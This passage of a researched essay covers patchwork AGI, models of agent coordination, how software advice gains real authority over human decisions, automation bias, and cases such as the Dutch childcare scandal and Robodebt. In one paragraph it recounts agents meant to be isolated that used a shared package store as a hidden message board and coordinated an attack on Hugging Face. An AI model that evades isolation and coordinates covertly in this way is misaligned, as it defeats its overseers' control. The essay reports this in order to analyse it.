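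General ability might build up gradually as a network of narrow systems gains skills, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues think it could even arise without an orchestrator, if agents buy skills from each other in a market. There might be no clear moment when general AI arrives. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems that no single member can solve, across enough different fields to count as general.

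The report example supports only part of this hypothesis. Four agents that can analyse a company together have one ability that none of them had alone, but they are still far from being able to do every job. Single agents have also improved so much since 2025 that one could probably write the report alone.

For a society with a ban, the bigger difficulty is that the agents in the example are limited but not narrow. Agent A has to understand an unfamiliar request, divide it up and judge what comes back, which today takes a general language model. If a ban removed such models, programmers could still connect a search program, a document reader and a statistics package in a fixed order, but the result would produce only financial reports, and somebody would have to plan a new combination for each new kind of request. So the hypothesis gives good reason to think that many limited general systems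 could add up to AGI, but much less reason to think that many narrow systems could.

A person could do the planning instead. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a patchwork may include people. They would still call the network patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs. If people set the objectives and choose which systems to combine, the network is more like an ordinary company with very good software.

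### A threshold at which agents begin to coordinate

Connecting agents does not guarantee that they will cooperate. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when a population of limited agents starts to divide work on its own.

In the model, agents meet in pairs and each chooses to "go" or "defer". If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3, but either could gain by going instead. If one goes and the other defers, they get 6 and 2, an average of 4. These roles might be writing code and reviewing it, for example, where two agents who both write would get in each other's way. If the agents can't tell who should take which role, they end up choosing at random and get 2.5 on average. Complementary roles are therefore worth an extra 1.5 per agent, on average, in each meeting.

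They can do so because each agent carries a record summarizing the roles it has taken before. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of how their records differ. The agent with the stronger history of going goes, and the other defers. Both choices then enter the records, which makes the same division more likely next time, while old entries fade.

Whether roles last depends on a number that Puelma Touzel calls the loop gain:

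loop gain = persistence of records × agents' skill at reading signals × quality of the channel between agents × strength of the roles

Channel quality covers both how clearly agents can read each other's records and how well the platform pairs them. If the loop gain is below one, differences between agents fade and no roles form. If it is above one, small accidental differences grow until the population splits into self-sustaining roles. Similarly, the sound from a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker dies away below a certain volume and grows into a howl above it.

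Because the factors multiply, a platform can push the population over the threshold by changing how it pairs agents, without changing any agent. Suppose the loop gain is 0.6 when the platform pairs agents at random, and doubles to 1.2 when it matches the agents with the strongest record of going ahead to those with the strongest record of deferring. Roles would then form, but testing each agent alone would give the same results under either pairing method.

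But routing can at most double the loop gain in this example, so a population that started at 0.4 would stay below the threshold. More generally, Puelma Touzel finds that at a given noise level, agents that read signals too poorly cannot form lasting roles, no matter how well a platform pairs them.

When there are many kinds of task, roles may appear one at a time, which gives observers some warning, or all at once. A monitor could in principle predict which will happen, because the spread of the agents' records already contains the pattern before any roles form. But the monitor would need access to the platform's records, and the platform would have to change slowly. In one example, making a platform's transitions easier to predict reduced its coordination efficiency by about 40 per cent. The platform's owner would bear that loss, while much of the harm from an undetected transition would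 fall on others.

Puelma Touzel derived these results from equations and computer simulations and ran no experiments on real AI agents. The model describes the division of labour, not general intelligence. A population can have stable coder and reviewer roles and still only be able to write software. The more modest but still important result for a ban is that tests of individual agents can miss a sudden change in what the group does.

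### Task skill and coordination as separate abilities

Puelma Touzel's agents differ only in the roles they have taken, but real agents also differ in what they can do. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) includes both differences in an economic model of firms that employ people, AI or a mixture. Competence is how well a firm's members perform tasks, and it raises output by the same proportion whatever the firm's size. Coordination determines how output per member changes as the firm grows.

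In a simple example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. The firm needs both skills, so the model measures its competence by the harmonic mean of its average scores, which stays low if either score is low. A firm of only coders has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a firm of only writers. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". A team of specialists can therefore beat a generalist who is better overall than any of them. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would have a competence of 4, more than twice that of any coder or writer alone but less than that of the mixed team.

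Coordination limits how far a firm can take this. In the same example, output per member peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members, where c is the members' average coordination score.

| Average coordination | Most productive size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (the specialists in the example) | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| Above 1 | No limit |

Better task skills do not change these firm sizes. An AI that became ten times better at coding and writing would only produce ten times as much. But once its coordination score passes 1, every added copy makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues show that in a large enough market, nearly all production then moves to one giant AI firm, even if the AI has only modest task skills. An improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark could therefore transform an economy that was already near the threshold.

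These results follow from the model's assumptions, including a formula that its authors admit is somewhat ad hoc. The model also contains only one type of AI, which firms can copy without limit, and people supply the different skills. Replacing the coders and writers with narrow programs is a natural extension, but it assumes that such programs can coordinate as people do.

The measurements that Imas and colleagues cite suggest that even general models coordinate badly:

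- Experiments by Toby Ord imply that a team with ten times as many agents produces only about three to five times as much.
- Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that systems made of several language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, depending on the test, often because agents misunderstood each other or lost information when handing work over.
- Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 per cent on planning tasks whose steps depend on each other.

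Ord's figure leaves out the time that a larger team saves, which may be the team's main advantage, and the other two results come from 2025 systems. Even so, these results make it unlikely that networks of current agents have passed the model's threshold. Errors also compound over a chain of handovers. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time and nobody checks the results, a four-step job succeeds about 81 per cent of the time and a 20-step job about 36 per cent. Patchwork AGI would need much more reliable handovers, because many human jobs have far more than 20 steps.

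### What a ban would have to cover

The proposed bans mostly define what a system may not be or do, and a court would probably have to decide whether a network of narrow systems counts as one system. If it does not, a regulator could approve every part of a general system without examining the whole. Testing every combination in advance is impractical because 100 approved systems can form about 3.9 million different groups of four.

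A law could instead forbid any combination of programs that can perform most cognitive tasks. But much ordinary software consists of programs that pass work to each other. An online shop may connect separate systems for search, recommendations, fraud detection, translation and delivery routes. An office computer with a browser, a spreadsheet and a programming language can help a capable person with almost any cognitive task. The law would have to exclude the person's contribution, which nobody has a good way to measure. Without such a measure, a law strict enough to ban a network that needs a person only to click "start" might also ban the online shop.

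A more promising approach is to regulate the orchestrator, the program that plans how to combine the narrow ones. If planning new combinations takes a general model, a ban on general models would also prevent a network of narrow programs from being general. Companies could still use fixed sequences of narrow programs, but people would have to design any new sequences. The ban would fail if a fairly small program could do the planning. A program that only chooses which narrow program should handle a request may need little computing power, in which case a cap on training compute would not cover it.

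Governments could also regulate the connections between AI systems. Tomašev and colleagues propose several such rules for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Every agent would have a registered identity tied to a legal owner. Some requests, such as those from an agent that runs code to one that holds data, would have to go through a monitored gateway. Small taxes would discourage agents from sending huge numbers of messages, and an automatic mechanism would slow or stop the market if activity rose suddenly.

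These rules are meant to make networks of agents safe, not to prevent them. But a government that wanted to withhold general AI could use them to keep handovers slow and expensive, because the patchwork argument implies that a sparse network is less likely to become general. This would also burden useful networks, including the hospital's. The rules could also miss private networks, because a company that ran thousands of agents in its own data centre would not need a public market or a shared protocol.

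### Whether a network without a common goal is as dangerous

Many fears about general AI concern a single agent that pursues one goal everywhere, and that hides its plans and resists being switched off because doing so helps it succeed. A network of services with separate, limited tasks has no such goal. Drexler argues that such a network therefore avoids many of these risks, and that its parts can check each other. Tomašev and colleagues similarly think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can observe messages between agents more easily than the reasoning inside an agent.

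The checks help more when the parts differ. If two independent programs each miss 10 per cent of dangerous plans, together they will miss only 1 per cent. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss nearly the same plans, so the second check may add almost nothing. A few companies supply most of the strongest models, so many apparently separate agents could share the same faults.

A common goal can also form within the network. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations, which can pursue aims that differ from those of their members. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face show how quickly AI agents can organise. Imas and colleagues recount that the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs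 about how the exercise was graded, and about 700 joined the attack. They coordinated poorly compared with a company, but well enough for the attack to succeed. But these were capable general agents. A weather model and a credit-scoring program could not have done the same, because neither can write a message or form a plan.

Narrow systems can still do harm together without a shared aim, as the navigation apps did on a small scale in Newtown. Trading programs that react to each other's sales can turn a small fall in prices into a crash. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market, without communicating. It may be hard to find out who is responsible or what to switch off in such cases, even though there is no hostile plan to defeat. In Puelma Touzel's model, the roles survive the removal of individual agents but can dissolve when the signals between agents become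 noisier, so stopping such a network would require interfering with its connections.

A combination of narrow systems without a common goal is thus less likely than a single general agent to try to take power for itself, though the people who use it may try to do so. Drexler expected limited services to have no use for aims such as acquiring resources, but thought the organisations using them might pursue those aims eagerly. A company or ministry with enough narrow systems could pursue its own goals with much of the reach of a general AI.

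## How advice becomes authority

When loan officers or doctors sign off on decisions that software recommends, their control over those decisions depends on how often they check the advice and what they do when they disagree with it.

### A model of formal and real authority

Economists have studied this problem in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) examine why people with the formal right to decide often lack real authority, or effective control. A company's top executives, for example, have the right to reject their divisions' projects but often just approve them. Aghion and Tirole argue that this happens because the people lower down know more about the choices.

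Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an adviser. They face several possible projects that look alike at first, some of them so bad that nobody would pick one blindly. The principal investigates, and with probability E she learns what every project is worth. A higher E costs her more effort. The adviser learns the same with probability e. What happens next depends on who knows what:

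- If the principal knows the options, she picks the project that is best for her, which is worth B, and overrules the adviser if necessary.
- If only the adviser knows them, he recommends his own favourite. On average it is worth only a share α of B to the principal, but that is better than nothing, so she approves it.
- If neither knows them, they do nothing and she gets nothing.

If the principal learns the options with probability E and the adviser with probability e, the adviser has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, when he knows the options and she doesn't. Her approval of his proposal, which Aghion and Tirole call "rubber-stamping", is sensible because without information of her own, she could only turn down a project that would probably help her or pick one at random.

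The principal's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus a deduction for her effort. Suppose B is 1 and the deduction is E²/2. She gets 1 if she learns the options and can expect αe if she relies on the adviser, so investigating a little more raises her expected benefit at a rate of 1 − αe and the deduction at a rate of E. Her payoff is highest when these rates are equal, at E = 1 − αe.

Now suppose she replaces a human adviser with a machine that knows more and whose recommendations suit her better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser chooses how hard to work, and works harder when the principal interferes less. Interference doesn't change how well a finished program works, so this example holds e constant.

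| | Human adviser | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the adviser knows the options (e) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Share of the benefit the principal keeps when the adviser chooses (α) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Principal's best chance of knowing the options herself (E) | 0.7 | 0.145 |
| Adviser's real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Principal's benefit after the cost of effort | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The principal makes 70 per cent of the decisions herself with the human adviser, but fewer than 15 per cent with the machine, whose recommendations determine 81 per cent. She keeps all her rights and is better off, so she has no reason to object.

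The adviser's real authority in this example is αe². The e is squared because an adviser who knows more has a recommendation more often and also gives the principal less reason to investigate. Even if the machine suited the principal's aims no better than the human adviser did, with an α of 0.6, its real authority would be 0.54.

A principal's right to overrule an adviser makes a difference only when both know the options, because otherwise the principal has nothing better to propose. Both know the options in 35 per cent of decisions with the human adviser but in only 14 per cent with the machine. A law that guarantees only the right to overrule software may therefore give people very little protection.

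Overload can shift real authority even to a mediocre adviser. If the principal divides her attention among five human advisers like the one above, her best E for each falls from 0.7 to 0.14, and each adviser's real authority rises from 0.15 to 0.43. Urgency has a similar effect in Aghion and Tirole's model, because a principal who loses money by waiting investigates only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the adviser enough.

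### The cost of trusting a machine too much

Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal knows α. Analyzing what happens when she is wrong about it requires extending their model. For a machine, α depends on how closely its objective matches what the principal wants. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might predict who will stay longest, although the employer cares more about who will do good work.

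Suppose the principal believes that α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3. She still investigates as little as before, and the machine's real authority is still 0.81, but her benefit falls to about 0.38. She would have done better with the human adviser, or even with no adviser, since she would have got 0.5 by investigating everything herself. Had she known the true α, she would have raised E to about 0.72 and got 0.54. Most of the damage therefore comes from her mistaken trust rather than from the low α itself.

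She might well discover her mistake. In a special case that Aghion and Tirole describe, α is the chance that both sides favour the same project. In 100 decisions, she and the machine would both know the options about 14 times. She would expect to disagree with the machine in one or two of those cases but would find about ten disagreements. This comparison works only if she independently investigates a fair sample of cases. If she checks only the easy ones, or relies on figures that the machine supplied, she may never find out.

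### A chess engine's authority over moves

Chess shows that a system can gain real authority without becoming more general. In correspondence chess, where players have days per move, the international federation lets them consult engines. The player chooses and submits every move, and so has all the formal authority. But an engine such as Stockfish plays far better than any human, and its objective, a good result on the board, is almost exactly what the player wants. Both e and α are therefore close to 1, so the player has little reason to analyse without the engine, and the engine's real authority over the moves is nearly complete.

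The match isn't perfect. An engine generally assumes the opponent will find the best replies, whereas a player who badly needs a win might prefer a risky move that a human opponent is likely to answer wrongly. Strong correspondence players also decide which lines the engine should examine for longer. For some years after 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a person working with an engine could still beat an engine alone, but that advantage has since shrunk to very little.

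Stockfish has become much stronger over the years but still only plays chess. It does not decide which tournaments a player enters. It has authority only over the questions people put to it, and they can choose not to ask. Organisers of ordinary tournaments forbid engines during play, so players there still choose their own moves, apart from openings they memorised from an engine at home.

### Whether people and AI do better together

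If people usually improved on a machine's advice, an organisation would have good reason to keep them involved. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did a task separately and together. Most of the systems were older, non-generative ones, so the analysis is a good guide to narrow tools.

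The analysis measures each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One study in the analysis found both patterns using the same design and equally accurate AI:

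| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human reviewer would be most useful where the software is weakest, and would become a hindrance as the software improved.

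Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. The combination still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though only 171 results allowed that comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation.

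The experiments behind these figures typically use tasks with an agreed right answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake. They measure how much each side knows, on the assumption that both have the same aim. A manager or judge may also need to notice that a program is optimising for the wrong thing, which a test of accuracy doesn't measure. These figures alone are therefore not a good reason for an employer to remove the human reviewer once the software becomes more accurate.

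People and AI can still complement each other. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that researchers have found gains whenever they statistically combined independent human and AI judgements. A hospital could ask a doctor for a diagnosis before showing the AI's, then combine the two with a formula. This would keep the doctor's knowledge in use, although some authority would pass to whoever chose the formula.

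### People who ignore good advice

The losses in these analyses are also evidence that people often reject good advice. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When the AI was more accurate, that person could have matched it by always agreeing. On average people did much worse, so they must have overruled it often and usually been wrong to do so.

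Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they saw it outperform a human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

Researchers can measure how far people move towards advice by calculating the weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. Someone who starts at 40, hears 60 and settles on 46 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) puts the average weight people give advice at about that level, although about 0.5 would usually be rational if the advice is well meant and independent. In one study it cites, family doctors who used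 AI to assess cancer risk gave it a weight of about 0.54.

Experience can make people harder to persuade. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested software that marks possible polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 39.5 per cent of examinations with the software, up from 31.9 per cent without it. The software made no significant difference to experienced doctors. They may have had less to gain, but Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that some were less enthusiastic about the software and so used it less effectively.

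Real people thus defer less readily than the principal in the model, which should slow the shift of authority to machines. But their reluctance may not protect human authority for long. If a bank finds that its loan officers lose money when they overrule the software, it can make them justify every override or stop allowing overrides. Officers who reject good advice keep their real authority for now, but they give the bank a reason to take away their formal authority as well.

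### Automation bias

People also make the opposite mistake of relying too much on automated output, which is called automation bias. They may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the principal defers to advice because that is her best choice given what she knows.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their results overall. But in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right at first switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. A time limit did not make these switches more common, but it made the errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

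The rate was also below 10 per cent in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both in a sample from the US Military Academy and among the general public. That experiment counted only people who followed wrong advice, so it missed any who overlooked a problem because the system had not flagged it.

Small obstacles can make automation bias worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An employer can therefore influence how much real authority its software has by how it designs a form. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation, tired employees will agree more often.

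Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which reviews research on AI that explains its output, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is reassuring about careful specialists, but less so about a clerk with hundreds of files to clear, whose incentives may be closer to those of the online workers.

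Automation bias makes a machine's authority more dangerous, but it is not the main reason people defer to machines. A person who follows a system that is right 95 per cent of the time may be acting reasonably, but will still approve nearly all of its mistakes.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

Someone who stops doing a task may eventually find it harder to check a machine that does it. The model represents this as a higher cost of investigating. If that cost doubles, a principal with the good machine investigates about 7 per cent of cases instead of 14.5 per cent, but her benefit only falls from 0.87 to 0.86, so she would hardly notice the loss of skill. It would matter more if she later learned that the machine's true α was 0.3. Her benefit could then be at most 0.41, compared with 0.54 if she had kept her old skills.

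The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres where doctors began using AI to find polyps in late 2021. In a 2025 study, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

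The doctors may have grown used to relying on the software to look for adenomas. In a separate study that Zhou mentions, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. But the Polish study did not randomise patients between the two periods, and the two groups of patients differed somewhat. It also did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

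The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the AI. Between the first and last phases, the share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm fell from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent among experienced doctors and rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent among inexperienced ones. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

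The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. But some of the inexperienced doctors in their trial performed few examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest effect.

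Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had learned with AI later performed better, although the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

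All this evidence covers months or a few years, and concerns people who mostly learned the task without AI. It cannot show what would happen to an institution whose staff had never worked without AI. Chess offers some hope, because players train with engines but still have to compete without them. A hospital or bank could similarly have its staff handle some cases without AI, though the results in those cases would be worse.

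### What people hand over to general assistants

General assistants can influence a much wider range of decisions than narrow tools can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace users' own value judgements, or lead users to act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or goes on to do.

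Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

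Some users handed decisions over to the assistant almost completely. They asked what to say to a romantic partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found clear signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, since many people who regret a message never return to tell the assistant.

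Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. Like the principal in the model, they seem to have been content to hand over the decision, at least in the short term. But ratings were well below average where users had visibly acted against their values. Among conversations that users chose to rate, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistant, its users or a change in who gave ratings caused the increase.

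These rates are weak evidence about narrow tools. A credit-scoring program can't write to somebody's partner or confirm a conspiracy theory. The users were also private individuals making decisions about their own lives, while an official who follows a score makes decisions about other people, whom the official may never meet. The study is most relevant to a society that bans more advanced AI but keeps today's general assistants.

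### When the law treats a score as a decision

European law has had to settle when advice counts as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions about individuals that are "based solely on automated processing". Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* calls that qualification a long-standing concern. A company might hope to avoid the rule by leaving the final step to someone else.

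In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had only calculated the score, and the bank had made the formal decision. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court still held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

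According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, the court relied on the factual finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it, but SCHUFA could have withheld that information if the court had treated only the bank as making a decision.

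The court looked at what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The bank was free to ignore the score but hardly ever did. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The prohibition has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, and the court left a German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

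The rule protects individuals from decisions about them, so it would normally not cover a forecast that determines a ministry's budget. The court also set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 99 per cent of applicants with poor scores clearly meets the test, but one that refuses 60 per cent might not.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The change would have let companies automate decisions needed for a contract even where a person could have made them. This would have made such decisions easier to justify, but it apparently would not have changed the court's test of what counts as an automated decision.

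Member states have since moved away from weakening Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which covers the data-protection part of the package, is dated February 20. *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft of the first compromise text dropped the proposal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional deal on the separate AI part on May 7, and that by June the two parts had "diverged sharply". The SCHUFA ruling therefore still seems to be the best guide to what counts as an automated decision.

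Courts and regulators that apply the ruling can't treat a high rate of agreement as proof of rubber-stamping. If a program's recommendations suit a bank's aims 90 per cent of the time, a loan officer who studies every file will agree with about nine in ten of them. An officer who reads nothing will agree with all ten, and over a small number of cases the two may look the same. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. A regulator could get a clearer answer by slipping deliberately wrong scores into the officer's files, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners.

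## Where decision systems already hold authority

Most of the evidence about how much authority decision systems hold comes from inquiries and lawsuits that began after people complained. It is richest for two welfare systems, in the Netherlands and Australia, and for an American tool that predicts how long patients will need nursing care. Armies publish much less about software that recommends targets. The United Arab Emirates and Albania have announced AI systems as members of their governments, but those announcements are weak evidence of who makes the decisions.

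### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 to July 2020, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to help choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It derived its warning signs from data instead of using a list written by officials. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the model rated people with low incomes as riskier than people with high incomes. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch ones.

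A civil servant had to review each flagged application, so formal authority stayed with a person. But Amnesty International found that reviewers received no information about why the model had given a high score. They could search a file for faults without being able to check whether there had been any good reason to suspect the family.

The score only triggered an investigation. The ruinous debts came from a strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Under that reading, parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, so a missing receipt for €200 could create a debt of €10,000.

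The AI Incident Database includes a report that the authorities had wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud since 2013. The model was one part of a harsh enforcement system. The figure does not measure the model's error rate, because the tax authority also investigated parents in groups, such as everyone who used a particular childcare agency. Some cases are also older than the model. Heikkila reported in Politico that Chermaine Leysner, a mother, received a bill for more than €100,000 in 2012 and spent nine years dealing with the consequences.

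In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of parents. Lawyers, two persistent members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws then revealed how many families it affected. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

The privacy regulator later fined the tax office €2.75 million, partly because the office had illegally treated dual nationality as a possible sign of risk. A second fine, of €3.7 million, was for a separate blacklist of 270,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). Yet the regulator wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the inquiry. It also said that an algorithm for detecting student grant fraud was discriminatory, as DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms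 to collect data* (2024) reports.

The finance ministry has since asked the state's lawyer whether choosing files by algorithm can count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the lawyer thought it probably can. If courts agree, the protection the SCHUFA ruling gave people with poor credit scores would also cover people whom a program merely selects for investigation.

### Robodebt

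Australia's Robodebt scheme needed no machine learning. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services checked those reports by dividing each person's yearly income from tax records by 26. If the result did not match the reported figures, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

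This method is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would show A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

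Such histories were common. About three quarters of the people affected had received Newstart or Youth Allowance. Only 20 to 40 per cent of recipients earned anything while on those benefits, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. For the others, any pay in the tax records came from a part of the year when they were not receiving the benefit.

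The department had the formal right to raise debts. Before Robodebt, its staff could ask employers for payslips when the records disagreed. The scheme shifted that work to the recipients, who had to disprove debts going back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. If they did not reply or could not find their old payslips, the calculated debt generally stood. The scheme had also begun as a budget measure, according to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, so officials who stopped it would have had to explain the loss of the promised savings.

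Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. An ordinary error rate would understate the problem, because raising a debt from an average alone was unlawful even if the average was right.

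Tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases while the scheme was running, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. But these first-level decisions were unpublished, and each settled only the individual case. The department did not appeal them, so no higher body had the chance to rule publicly on the method. The scheme ended when a case reached the Federal Court in 2019. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year and a further A$475 million in 2025.

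Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Her report also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), though both were supposed to protect the public from such failures.

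In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser gains real authority by knowing more than the person in charge. Robodebt gained it despite having less information than a clerk could get from a few payslips, and anyone could have repeated its arithmetic on a calculator. Its output was binding because the department acted on it by default and left recipients to prove it wrong.

### nH Predict and American nursing care

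Medicare Advantage is a private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays insurers a set amount per member, so an insurer keeps more of the money when members spend fewer days in nursing facilities. naviHealth, a company in the same group as the insurer UnitedHealthcare, makes nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days a patient will need. It compares the patient with similar people in a database of about six million, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026).

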